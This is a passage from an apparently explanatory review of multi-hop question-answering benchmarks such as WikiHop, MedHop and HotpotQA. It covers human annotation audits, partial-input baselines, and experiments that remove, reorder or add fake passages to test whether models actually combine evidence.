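About 74% of the judged questions had an answer that followed or was likely, and 55.9% of those needed several documents:

$$0.74 \times 0.559 \approx 0.41$$

About 41% of the judged questions were both answerable and multi-document. If the questions without a majority count as failures, the figure is 37%. This is close to the 45% from the close reading, but the two procedures excluded different questions.

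The annotator in the close reading could see all the documents and candidates, and excluded 26% of the questions because more than one candidate was plausible. The crowd workers could not have noticed this problem because they saw only one answer and the chain leading to it. Either "West Suffolk is in England" or "West Suffolk is in Suffolk" would presumably have looked fine to them.

The crowd workers, however, said one document was enough for about 33% of the judged questions (0.74 × 0.441), compared with 9% in the close reading. The annotator apparently counted only documents that gave enough information about both the subject and the answer, while the crowd workers also accepted strong hints.

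In the close reading, 54% of the questions had a single supported answer, whether it took one document or several. If 55.9% of those need several documents by the crowd's standard, about 30% of WikiHop meets both standards. This estimate assumes that ambiguous questions are as likely as others to need several documents, which nobody has checked.

### The validated test set and the two human scores

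Welbl and colleagues used the same crowdsourcing method to select the better questions in WikiHop's test set. The validated set contains the questions for which at least two of three workers chose "follows", rather than judging the answer merely likely, and at least two chose "multiple".

This removes many bad questions, but the workers again saw only the chain to the correct answer, so a question with two true answers could still pass.

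An annotator read the documents for 100 unfiltered WikiHop questions and chose the marked answer for 74. The annotator had known nine of the answers beforehand. On 100 validated questions from the development set, human accuracy was 85%.

In their abstract, Welbl and colleagues compare the 85% human score with 54.5% for their best model. This makes the gap look larger than it was, because only the model's score comes from the full test set. The same model reached 59.8% on the validated test set. For unfiltered questions, the appropriate human score is 74%.

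The annotator's score of 74% limits what can be concluded from the leaderboard, the public ranking of models by test score, because a perfect reader might score about the same. On the mix of questions found in the close reading, a perfect reader would get the 54 clear questions right, and would have 67 if they also got half of the 26 ambiguous ones. To reach 74, they would need to get seven of the 20 questions whose marked answer the documents don't support, by guessing or from background knowledge.

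Models later scored above the annotator's 74%. They may be better readers, but unlike the annotator, they also trained on WikiHop questions, from which they can learn what Wikidata usually lists, such as whether it gives a county or a country. Above roughly this level, we can't tell from the score alone whether a model reads better or knows the labels better. The exact threshold is uncertain because the 74% comes from only 100 questions and has a margin of error of about nine points.

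Jiang and colleagues reported that their 2019 neural network answered 67.2% of all development questions correctly. Among questions labeled "follows", it correctly answered 73.5% of those also labeled "multiple" and 72.9% of those labeled "single". So unsupported answers lowered its overall score, but questions that needed several documents were no harder for it than questions that needed one.

If those groups match the majority verdicts in the crowd study, the model must also have picked the marked answer on about 60% of the remaining questions. In most of these, the majority did not think the chain established the answer. Some will be "likely" cases, and some will have better evidence elsewhere in the documents. But 60% is high enough to suggest that the model was also using other cues.

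### Why MedHop has less human evidence

MedHop was harder to check than WikiHop. Ordinary crowd workers could not do it, because judging whether one drug affects another through a chain of proteins takes specialist knowledge. MedHop's questions also involve more document paths and harder texts.

Welbl and colleagues had an annotator look at 100 development questions with only the documents on the path to the correct answer. The annotator judged that the answer followed from the documents or was likely in 68% of cases. In most of the others, a document did not mention a protein interaction that the chain depended on.

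The 68% figure is generous because the annotator did not have to find the relevant abstracts among dozens of others, and did not check whether the documents also supported one of the wrong candidates. There is also no figure for how accurately people answer MedHop questions, so a model's score cannot be compared with a human score.

For the validated test set, Welbl and colleagues themselves checked 20% of MedHop's test questions (about 109) and kept those where the text implied the answer and several documents were necessary. All the accuracy figures they report for this set are multiples of 1/49, so it almost certainly has 49 questions. Each question is then worth about two percentage points, and a score of 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points.

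### Checks on newer datasets

Nobody appears to have re-annotated either WikiHop or MedHop in full. Some newer multi-hop datasets have been checked more strictly. In *DocSkill* (2026), which introduces a set of questions about long documents in ten languages, two annotators assessed each of 1,200 questions, and a third settled disagreements. They checked that the question was valid, the answer was correct, the evidence was sufficient, and more than one page was needed to answer. All four conditions held for 95.3% of these questions.

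*REALHOP* (2026) adapts questions from MuSiQue and adds distractor sentences to the passages. Its annotators checked that the evidence matched the question and supported the marked answer, and that the added sentences did not also lead to that answer. They accepted 98 of 100 questions after a third annotator settled the disagreements.

These audits cover questions that had already passed a selection step, so it is fairer to compare them with WikiHop's validated set than with WikiHop as a whole. High raw agreement can also be misleading. The first two annotators in REALHOP agreed on 95 of the 100 questions, but each accepted nearly all of them, so they would have agreed on about 91 by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement is about 0.42, higher than the WikiHop workers' but still far from perfect.

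## How far models get without combining passages

Human readers can tell whether one passage is enough for them to answer a question, but they may miss cues that a program picks up from thousands of training questions. Researchers therefore also tested models that cannot combine passages. Some score each sentence or paragraph separately, and others receive none of the text.

If such a model does well, a high score from another model is weak evidence that the other model navigates. The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

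$$\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{the model navigates})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{the model does not navigate})}$$

A score of 65% would be strong evidence that a model combines passages if models that can't do so scored 12%. If they score 60%, it is weaker evidence, because the extra five points may just come from better use of the same cues.

The experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and used the neural networks of that time. A stronger model could probably answer more questions correctly without combining passages.

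### Rules that barely read

Welbl and colleagues tried five simple rules. Let $n(c,d)$ be the number of times document $d$ mentions candidate $c$, and let $N_r(c)$ be the number of training questions with relation $r$ whose correct answer is $c$. The rules are:

- Pick a candidate at random. The expected accuracy is the average of $1/|C_q|$ over all questions.
- Pick the candidate that the documents mention most often: $\hat{a} = \arg\max_{c \in C_q} \sum_{d \in S_q} n(c,d)$.
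- Pick the candidate that was most often correct for this relation in training: $\hat{a} = \arg\max_{c \in C_q} N_r(c)$.
- Use TF-IDF keyword search: $\hat{a} = \arg\max_{c \in C_q} \max_{d \in S_q} \text{TF-IDF}(q + c, d)$.
- Use Document-cue, which checks only which documents are present.

The table shows accuracy on the full test sets. It includes two neural networks, FastQA and BiDAF, which take all the passages joined into one text as input and copy an answer from it without being given the candidates.

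| | WikiHop | WikiHop, masked | MedHop | MedHop, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.5% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| Most mentioned | 10.6% | 13.9% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Most frequent answer for the relation | 38.8% | 12.0% | 58.4% | 10.4% |
| TF-IDF | 25.6% | 14.4% | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| Document-cue | 36.7% | 7.4% | 44.9% | 15.2% |
| FastQA | 25.7% | 35.8% | 23.1% | 31.3% |
| BiDAF | 42.9% | 54.5% | 47.8% | 33.7% |

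Picking the candidate that the passages mention most often works no better than guessing. The datasets' design prevents this shortcut by including chains of passages that lead to wrong candidates, so those candidates' names appear often too.

Knowing which answers are common is much more useful. On WikiHop, a rule that looks only at the relation and the candidates comes within about four points of BiDAF. On the unmasked version of MedHop, the rule picks the drug that was most often correct in training, without reading any abstracts. It beats BiDAF by almost 11 points and is the most accurate method Welbl and colleagues tried on that version.

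The validated test sets don't solve this problem. On WikiHop's validated set, the frequency rule scores 44.2%, Document-cue 41.7% and TF-IDF 36.7%. TF-IDF scores 11 points higher than on the unvalidated set, while random guessing gains less than a point. TF-IDF improves even though annotators selected the validated questions because they need several documents. Presumably the faulty labels that the annotators removed had lowered every method's score.

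With masking, none of these rules scores more than about two points above random guessing on either dataset. BiDAF improves on WikiHop, probably because one placeholder is easier to copy out than a name of several words. On MedHop, where drug names were already single words, BiDAF loses 14 points, which suggests that it had been recognizing popular drugs. Its masked scores are still far above those of the rules, so it must be using something in the text, but that could come from a single passage.

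### A question without its subject

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, hid part of the question from BiDAF. The first word of a WikiHop query is the relation, such as "country_of_citizenship". If a model gets only this word, the word indicates what kind of answer to look for but not whom the question is about.

BiDAF gave exactly the right answer to 42.0% of WikiHop's development questions in this condition, compared with 43.8% when it saw the whole query. On SQuAD, the same restriction cut its score from 67.9% to 7.0%.

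A model that isn't given the question's subject has no starting point for a chain of articles. It could try to work out which article leads to all the others, but BiDAF is unlikely to have done this. BiDAF could therefore have got almost all of its WikiHop score without following a chain from the subject.

Matching words between question and text, which worked on SQuAD, does not explain this result. Sugawara and colleagues also identified the sentence that shares the most words with each question, and it contained the correct answer for 76.3% of SQuAD questions but only 4.2% of WikiHop questions. Welbl and colleagues had separated the answer from the question's words, but BiDAF could do about as well as before by looking for text that typically surrounds an answer of the right kind.

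Sugawara and colleagues set aside the WikiHop questions that BiDAF could solve from the first two words of the query or that had the answer in the best-matching sentence, which left 36.9% of the dataset. BiDAF got only 2.3% of these remaining questions exactly right even with the full query, but that figure is partly circular because they had selected the questions by BiDAF's failures. The remaining questions are also not all good tests of reasoning. In a sample of 30, they judged only ten to be valid, and eight of those required several sentences.

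### Reading one sentence at a time

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that cannot connect two sentences, let alone two passages. A neural network turns the question into a vector $h_q$ and each sentence $s_i$ into a vector $h_{s_i}$. The model then scores each sentence with a matrix of learned weights $W$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

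$$S_i = h_{s_i}^{\top} W h_q, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Each sentence's probability depends on the scores of all the sentences, but the score $S_i$ depends only on the question and sentence $i$. The model picks the sentence with the highest score and is counted correct if that sentence contains the answer. A stronger version of the model first compares the individual words of the sentence with those of the question.

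| Picks a sentence containing the answer | WikiHop | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 6.5% | 5.4% | 22.1% |
| Simple model | 60.9% | 45.4% | 70.0% |
| Stronger model | 66.1% | 57.2% | 88.0% |

One HotpotQA question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reader is meant to learn first that the family is involved in the Oberoi Group and then look up the group. But the sentence that names Delhi calls the group "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which nearly repeats the question, so a model can pick that sentence without connecting the family to the group.

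Chen and Durrett conclude that more than half of the questions in both datasets do not require multi-hop reasoning. That conclusion is too strong, because finding a sentence that contains the answer is easier than answering the question. In the gardens question, the model would be counted as correct for choosing the sentence about the coasts of the Arabian Sea, which mentions the answer, India, alongside three other candidates.

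Chen and Durrett acknowledge this problem for HotpotQA but think it affects a minority of questions. It may be more serious for WikiHop, which by design includes passages that mention rival candidates. The 60.9% is better understood as a rough upper estimate of the share of questions this simple model could answer. Even so, it is more than nine times the rate for a random sentence, so single sentences reveal a lot about where the answer is.

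### Answering without any passages

Chen and Durrett's second model doesn't use the passages at all. It scores each candidate answer against the question the same way the first model scores sentences, and picks the one with the highest score.

This model answered 59.7% of WikiHop's development questions correctly. Three published systems that read the passages had scored 56.0% (Coref-GRU), 62.8% (MHQA-GRN) and 64.8% (Entity-GCN). Coref-GRU is a network with extra links between mentions of the same thing. MHQA-GRN and Entity-GCN pass information along a graph that connects mentions across documents.

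A model with no access to the passages beat one of the three systems designed for the task and came within about five points of the best one. It also did far better than choosing the most frequent answer, so the question and candidates contain useful information beyond how often each answer is correct.

Entity-GCN's five-point lead doesn't show how much it gained from reading, because nobody reported which questions both models got right. The overlap could be anywhere from 24.5% of the questions (64.8 + 59.7 − 100) to 59.7%. With the largest overlap, Entity-GCN would have solved only about 13% of the questions that the other model missed (5.1 of 40.3 percentage points), which is close to random guessing. With the smallest, it would have solved all of them. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and a score on just those missed questions would have been much more informative than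 the overall score.

### What the candidates give away

One cue is the type of answer. Chen and Durrett describe a question about the employer of a person named Navarro. The National Autonomous University of Mexico is the only candidate that is an organization and could employ him, so a model can choose it without reading the passages. WikiHop's candidates are supposed to be of the right type, but one odd entry in the database is enough to add an implausible candidate.

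Models also do better when the correct answer is one that recurs often, even after the filtering before release. *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2018) breaks down the accuracy of its model, Entity-GCN, by relation. The model was right about 85.5% of political parties and 83.0% of record labels, but only 51.0% of birthplaces and 29.9% of founding dates. The same few parties and labels are often the correct answer, while a particular date rarely recurs. However, the questions about parties and labels also have shorter lists of candidates, which makes them easier for any model.

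A name in the question can also be almost enough to identify the answer, as with "Hanging Gardens of Mumbai." Another WikiHop question asks for the publisher of *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, which is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The gold chain goes through the journal's article and the article on a professional society, but the journal's title begins with the publisher's initials.

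In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) measured how much names reveal in a different set of factual questions. They tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. But it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, so it may have been guessing from the name both times.

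In 12% of the questions, the subject's name contained the answer, as "Apple Watch" contains "Apple". Given only a person's first or last name, BERT included the right country in its top three guesses for nationality in 56% of cases. When Poerner and colleagues removed the questions with such helpful names, the accuracy of the smaller version of BERT dropped from 29.2% to 20.2%.

These percentages don't carry over directly to WikiHop. An article usually repeats its subject's name, so WikiHop's filter should already have removed most questions in which the name contains the answer. But the filter doesn't remove questions in which the name only hints at the answer, as an Italian-sounding surname does, and a list of candidates makes such hints more useful because the model has fewer countries to choose from.

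Newer models can still use names as clues. In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026), a language model predicts a person's nationality by recalling famous people with the same name and combining their nationalities. This worked better than asking for the nationality directly.

### Would another format help?

Chen and Durrett suspected that multiple choice was part of the problem, so they converted each dataset to the other's format. In HotpotQA, a model normally answers by selecting a *span*, a stretch of words in the text. To make it multiple choice, they listed each correct answer with nine entities chosen at random from the passages. They converted WikiHop to the span format by removing the candidate answers and training models to find the first mention of the correct one.

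One of the two models compared is a memory network, which goes over the text several times and updates its representation of the question each time. This should suit multi-step reasoning. The other, BiDAF++, is an extended version of BiDAF that isn't explicitly designed for such reasoning.

| Accuracy on multiple choice | WikiHop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Memory network | 61.8% | 68.8% |
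| BiDAF++ | 61.3% | 70.0% |
| BiDAF++ trained on spans | 59.9% | 76.0% |

When the models trained on lists of candidate answers, access to the passages improved their accuracy by about two points at most, and BiDAF++ and the memory network looked equally good. BiDAF++ did better in the span format, where models must extract the answer from the text. It found the exact answer for 42.5% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 18.8% for the memory network. On WikiHop, the figures were 24.2% and 13.5%.

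The last row of the table shows BiDAF++ trained to find answer spans and given candidates only at test time. On HotpotQA, it scored six points higher than BiDAF++ trained on candidates, so the passages contained useful information that the model had not learned to use when it could rely on the candidate list. WikiHop showed no such gain, but the training there was cruder because it treated the first mention of the answer as the correct span. In the gardens question, the first mention of India might be in the Arabian Sea passage, which would teach the model to look in the wrong place.

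As Chen and Durrett added more random candidate answers to HotpotQA questions, all the models became less accurate, but the model that saw no passages stayed close to the others. This is not surprising, because random entities are often of the wrong type. If a question asks for a city, it makes little difference whether the list includes five actors or 50. Chen and Durrett note that well-chosen candidates might have made the test harder.

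They recommend span training but don't claim that it produces multi-hop reasoning. BiDAF++ could still have found its spans by matching single sentences.

### One paragraph at a time on HotpotQA

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that has to answer the question, not just find a relevant sentence. BERT reads the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, so it cannot use information from one paragraph when reading another. For each paragraph, it proposes an answer and estimates how likely it is that the paragraph contains no answer. The model then gives the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

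It scored 67.1 in F1, a measure out of 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.8, though on a different set of questions.

Min and colleagues then tested people on 200 *bridge questions*, which link two paragraphs through a bridge entity. Graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4. Others, who saw all but the paragraph needed for the first step, scored 82.1, only about five points lower.

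To find out why, they examined 100 bridge questions:

| What they found | Share |
|---|---|
| The question needs both paragraphs | 27% |
| The other paragraphs contain no plausible rival answer | 35% |
| Part of the question is enough to identify the answer | 26% |
| The question involves only one step | 8% |
| The marked answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

The largest group includes a question about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The reader is meant to identify the actress first, but only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so the reader can answer without using the film. A reader searching all of Wikipedia would need the film to identify the right actress.

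More text would not help with the 26% of questions that give more clues than a reader needs. One of these questions is which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company has only one founder, so a reader can ignore the rest of the description.

BERT could use answer types much as BiDAF did on WikiHop. When Min and colleagues kept only five words of each question, starting with the question word, the single-paragraph model still scored 52.1.

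The model struggled when it needed two facts. About 45% of HotpotQA's *comparison questions*, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, clearly require information about both things being compared. On these it scored 54.5, which is close to chance for a choice between two answers. Since the model seems unable to combine paragraphs, its high overall score is more convincing as evidence about the dataset.

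Min and colleagues also tried to find better distractors. They replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with ones that the model rated as likely to contain the answer, and its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Training the model on paragraphs chosen this way brought its score back up to 60.1. The new distractors had misled the model as first trained, but they had not made it necessary to combine paragraphs.

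The score fell to 38.4 when the model was given ten paragraphs retrieved from all of Wikipedia. Much of this drop came from the search. With 500 retrieved paragraphs the model scored 39.1, and adding the two intended paragraphs raised this to 53.1. A model can therefore score low in this setting because it never received the evidence, rather than because it failed to combine it.

This breakdown is for HotpotQA, and WikiHop's probably differs. WikiHop's passages are designed to lead to competing answers, so the 35% category should be smaller, but its candidate lists add cues that HotpotQA lacks. Even datasets with similar formats can have different shortcuts. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, found that word overlap often revealed the answer in a small subset of HotpotQA but not in 2WikiMultiHopQA,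 where many answers were in the first sentence of a paragraph.

### Do better models use the shortcuts?

A dataset can contain a shortcut that a particular model doesn't rely on. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that a model trained on part of the input is a different model from one trained on all of it. The first model's score shows what information that part contains, but not whether the second model uses it.

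Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. Annotators' habits in writing the second sentence often reveal the label, so a model can get it right without the first. The researchers took examples that simple models had answered correctly and rewrote the first sentence to change the correct label, leaving the second as it was.

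A model that relied only on that sentence would have kept giving the old label. The language model RoBERTa, trained on the original data with full access to the context, got about three quarters of the 600 rewritten examples right. It had learned to use the context even though its training data often made this unnecessary. But when the label changed from "neutral" to "follows", it was right only 42% of the time.

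This doesn't prove that models trained on WikiHop behave the same way, but the masked version gives some direct evidence. A model that sees only the question and placeholders has no basis for choosing an answer. Entity-GCN nevertheless scored 70.5% on the masked development set, higher than on the unmasked one, and *BAG* (Cao, Fang and Tao, 2019) reports 70.9% for a similar network. These models can clearly answer from the text. But they were trained on masked questions, and the same networks may still rely on names when names are available.

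Masking doesn't settle whether models combine passages, either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) warns that a dataset can contain easy patterns that are visible only with the full input, so a dataset on which partial-input models fail may still have shortcuts. On masked WikiHop, all five simple rules do about as well as guessing. But when De Cao and colleagues removed the graph from Entity-GCN, so that it judged each mention of a candidate only by the question and the text around that mention, it answered 63.2% of the masked questions correctly.

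## What happens when passages are added, removed or edited

A model that can't combine passages may still do well on these tests, but this doesn't show how other models get their answers, so researchers have also changed the passages to see how the answers change. If a model follows a chain of passages, it should do worse when part of the chain is missing, and changes to other passages should make little difference.

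### Giving a model only the gold chain

Welbl and colleagues gave BiDAF and FastQA only the documents on the path from the subject to the correct answer. These are the accuracies on the full test sets:

| | WikiHop, all documents | WikiHop, gold chain | MedHop, all documents | MedHop, gold chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 42.9% | 57.9% | 47.8% | 86.4% |
| BiDAF, masked | 54.5% | 81.2% | 33.7% | 99.3% |
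| FastQA | 25.7% | 44.5% | 23.1% | 54.6% |
| FastQA, masked | 35.8% | 65.3% | 31.3% | 51.8% |

The models did much better when the relevant documents were selected for them, which is the main evidence that selecting documents was the bottleneck. Welbl and colleagues suggest that learning to select relevant documents before reading may be among the most promising directions for future models.

However, removing the other documents also removes most of the wrong answers. In the gardens question, the gold chain consists of the gardens passage and the Mumbai passage. Without the Arabian Sea passage, Iran, Pakistan and Somalia no longer appear, so a model that ignores the gardens and looks for any country will find India. The masked version is even easier, because the model only has to copy the one placeholder in the text.

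Welbl and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that the models can identify the answer when few or no plausible false candidates are present, especially on MedHop, where an abstract tends to discuss only one candidate drug. They also note that a model can learn what a placeholder looks like. (FastQA apparently did not learn this on MedHop, or it would have scored much higher than 51.8%.)

The human judgments described earlier show how much elimination matters. An annotator who read the gold chains of 100 MedHop questions thought the answer followed or was likely in 68% of cases. BiDAF answered 99.3% of questions correctly from the same kind of input. It must therefore have been right about nearly all the questions whose chain does not support the answer, and it can't have inferred those answers from the chain.

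The evidence from WikiHop is similar but weaker. Crowd workers saw the gold chains and, in cases where a clear majority agreed, judged that the fact followed or was likely about 74% of the time. BiDAF scored 81.2% on the masked chains. The workers often disagreed with each other, so the gap between the two figures could partly be noise.

Picking out the gold chain also requires information that no real selection method would have, because the chain is the path that ends at the correct answer. On MedHop, choosing the right final abstract is almost the same as choosing the right drug. The experiment does show that the other documents lower BiDAF's score on masked WikiHop by about 27 points, and a model that could reliably follow the path would not lose those points. But it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having the path and how much from the absence of rival answers.

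### Removing documents that name no candidate

In another experiment, Welbl and colleagues kept the rival answers but removed connecting text by discarding every document that mentioned none of the candidates, including documents at the start of the chains. For the gardens question, this would remove the gardens passage but keep the Mumbai and Arabian Sea passages.

The discarded documents cannot state the answer. If a model does worse without them, it had presumably been using them together with other documents. All the figures below are for the masked versions:

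| | WikiHop | WikiHop, validated | MedHop | MedHop, validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, all documents | 54.5% | 59.8% | 33.7% | 42.9% |
| BiDAF, after removal | 44.6% | 57.7% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| FastQA, all documents | 35.8% | 38.0% | 31.3% | 30.6% |
| FastQA, after removal | 38.0% | 41.2% | 28.6% | 24.5% |

Welbl and colleagues conclude that BiDAF can use information across documents. Its drop of about ten points on WikiHop supports this, because it is far too large to be due to chance in a test of 2,451 questions.

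A model that follows chains of documents should lose the most on the validated questions, which annotators had confirmed need several documents. But BiDAF lost only 2.1 points on them. If these questions make up about a third of the test set, as the crowd workers' judgments suggest, BiDAF lost about 14 points on the rest. The extra documents therefore helped mainly with questions that nobody had confirmed need several documents.

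One possible explanation is that the subject's own article shows what kind of thing the subject is. For example, a model that learns the subject is a river can favor candidates that appear in text about rivers. This uses two documents without needing to find the link between them.

On MedHop, the evidence is very thin. If the validated set has 49 questions, as its percentages suggest, BiDAF went from 21 correct answers (42.9%) to 18 (36.7%), and the drop of 6.2 points is three questions. Even if three answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, a result that lopsided would happen by chance a quarter of the time. FastQA also lost three questions, going from 15 to 12. (The paper's text gives this drop as 4.1 points, which would be two questions, but the accuracies in its table imply 6.1.)

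On WikiHop, removing documents that contained no candidate answers raised FastQA's masked accuracy by 2.2 points, while reducing the input to the gold chain raised it by 29.5. The gold chain is shorter, so length may explain some of the difference, but rival answers were probably the main difficulty.

### The answer passage without the rest of the chain

A simple control for the gold-chain experiment is to give a model only the last passage of the chain. If it does almost as well as with the whole chain, the earlier passages were not helping it much.

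In *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) used HotpotQA to test how changing the input passages affects models. They left out comparison questions and put the two supporting passages in order, with the passage containing the answer last. If both passages contained the answer, they used the passages' titles to work out the order, and dropped the question if this failed. They trained and tested each model separately on each kind of input.

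| F1 | Answer passage only | Both passages, in order | Both passages, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA's baseline model | 70.0 | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| BERT | 77.9 | 79.2 | 75.3 |

Adding the passage that is supposed to make the question answerable raised scores by only about one point. When the two passages were in random order, both models did worse with it than without it. BERT identified which of the two contained the answer only 87% of the time, so the extra passage was partly a distraction.

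The missing passage did contain useful information. Wang and colleagues added a component that matches the answer passage against both the question and the other passage, and the baseline model then scored 74.3 with both passages. To check whether the model had improved only because it was larger, they gave it the answer passage twice. It scored 70.2, about the same as the original model, so the other passage added about four points for a model designed to use it.

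Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, a version of HotpotQA that mixes passages in 24 languages, turn this kind of comparison into a formula. They call it the *complete-chain gain*:

$$\text{gain} = S_{\text{both}} - \max(S_{\text{bridge}},\; S_{\text{answer}},\; S_{\text{none}})$$

Each $S$ is the model's score with both passages, only the one that identifies the bridge entity, only the one that contains the answer, or neither. The gain is the score with both passages minus the highest of the other three scores. Including the score with no passages ensures that a model that already knows the answer gets no credit for having them.

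In Wang and colleagues' results, BERT scored 79.2 with both passages and 77.9 with only the answer passage, so having both raised its score by at most about 1.3 points over its best score with one passage or none. The gain would be smaller if BERT scored above 77.9 with only the other passage or with no passage.

Barati and colleagues point out that a positive gain does not prove that a model's internal reasoning is sound. A gain of zero is also hard to interpret. A current language model would answer the gardens question correctly under all four conditions, so its gain would be zero even if it did reason from the gardens to Mumbai to India when it had both passages.

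The comparison also has the same weakness as the gold-chain experiment. Without other passages, the answer passage may contain only one plausible answer, which the model could pick without using the rest of the chain. A fairer test would remove one supporting passage and keep the distractors.

### Disconnected reasoning

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues designed such a test in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020). They use *disconnected reasoning* to mean finding the supporting facts without using one to find another.

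One example question is, in effect, which country gained independence when the Cold War started. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. A reader should use the date to find the country. But if only one passage mentions a country gaining independence at a particular time, a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War started.

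The test asks each question twice. In one copy, the passage about the Cold War is missing, and in the other, the passage about India is missing. All the distractors stay. The model gives answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ with confidence scores $s(a_1)$ and $s(a_2)$, and the more confident answer counts:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} s(a)$$

If $\hat{a}$ is correct, the model could have answered the question without seeing both passages together. When there are more than two supporting passages, the test covers every way of dividing them into two groups, and a correct answer for any one division is enough to show that the model could have answered without seeing them all together.

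Trivedi and colleagues tested XLNet, a 2019 language model, this way on HotpotQA. Its answer F1 was 71.9, and it fell by only 17.5 points when the model never saw both supporting passages at once, about the same drop as for a much simpler network. On a stricter measure that also requires identifying the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the simpler network by 14 points, but only three of those points depended on connecting the passages. Most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA had therefore come from getting better at answering without connecting the passages.

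A version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time served as a check. Its scores should not drop without the full set of passages, and they were almost identical in both conditions.

The 17.5 points probably underestimate how much XLNet connected information across passages. A model that knows the Cold War began in 1947 can correctly link that date to the passage about India, but the test counts this as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair to the model. A model may also connect passages when it has them and guess when one is missing. If the guess is right, the test gives it no credit for connecting them in the original question.

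The researchers also used this idea to make HotpotQA harder. Each question becomes a group of three versions, one with both supporting paragraphs and two that are each missing one of them. The model has to identify which sets of paragraphs are sufficient, and it scores zero for the whole group if it gets any version wrong. In the Cold War example, a disconnected model that can't find the Cold War passage might choose one about a war that began in 1950, without detecting that 1950 doesn't match the date of India's independence.

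When trained specifically for disconnected reasoning, XLNet could reach an answer F1 of 59.8 on the original dataset and 40.7 on the harder version. The harder version is clearly a better test, but a model could still score about 40 on it without connecting any information.

The test needs labels for the supporting passages, and WikiHop has none. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, describe a way to build incomplete inputs without such labels. They keep only the sentence that contains the answer, either alone or surrounded by irrelevant text. They also pair one relevant paragraph with an irrelevant one. A model that still answers correctly and confidently has probably learned a shortcut. They aimed to train models to be less confident on such inputs, but a simple penalty can also lower a model's confidence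 when the evidence is complete.

### Adding a passage that fits the shortcut

Researchers can add a passage that misleads a model only if the model takes a shortcut. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, looked at 50 of HotpotQA's bridge questions and found that they could answer 26 by matching words in the question with a single passage.

One question asks for the headquarters of the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier. One passage says he worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and another says the company's headquarters are in Mumbai. None of the distractor passages mentions a headquarters, so a model can find "Mumbai" without identifying the company.

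Jiang and Bansal's program makes a fake passage in three steps:

1. It copies the passage that contains the answer.
2. It replaces the answer with a similar word, in this case "Delhi".
3. It replaces the name of the bridge entity with a random title, in this case "Valencia Street Circuit".

The new passage describes an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, with headquarters in Delhi. The correct answer is still Mumbai, because Warrier didn't work for that company. But a model that just looks for a headquarters now has two to choose from, and the model in this example changed its answer to Delhi.

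No other passage would mention the random title, which could reveal that the passage is fake, so the program adds a real passage that mentions it. There is still no path from the question's subject to the fake passages, whereas in WikiHop a path leads to every wrong candidate.

This table shows how often a neural network similar to BiDAF gave exactly the right answer:

| | Original passages | With fake passages |
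|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.3% | 26.7% |
| Ordinary training, with labels for the supporting sentences | 43.1% | 34.0% |
| Training with fakes | 41.6% | 37.7% |
| Training with fakes and labels | 45.1% | 44.7% |

After ordinary training, the network lost more than 15 points when tested with fake passages. Jiang and Bansal left the comparison questions, about 21% of the set, unchanged, so the loss on the other questions must have been about 20 points. In 96% of the new errors, the network's answer included text from a fake passage. They also checked 50 examples and found none in which a fake passage made the marked answer wrong, so the errors show that the network had been relying on shortcuts.

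It is less clear whether training with fakes taught the network to check that the company was Warrier's employer or to recognize fake passages. The fakes aren't subtle. One names a company after a racetrack, Valencia Street Circuit, and wrongly places Delhi in Maharashtra. Jiang and Bansal ruled out one such cue by showing that networks trained without the extra real passages did equally well when those passages were present, but they could not rule out every oddity in the text.

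Trivedi and colleagues later compared this method with their own. They trained XLNet for disconnected reasoning and measured its F1 for the answer and the supporting sentences together. It scored 47 on the dataset with fakes, 36 on their version with missing paragraphs, and 33 when they combined the two methods.

### ChainCheck

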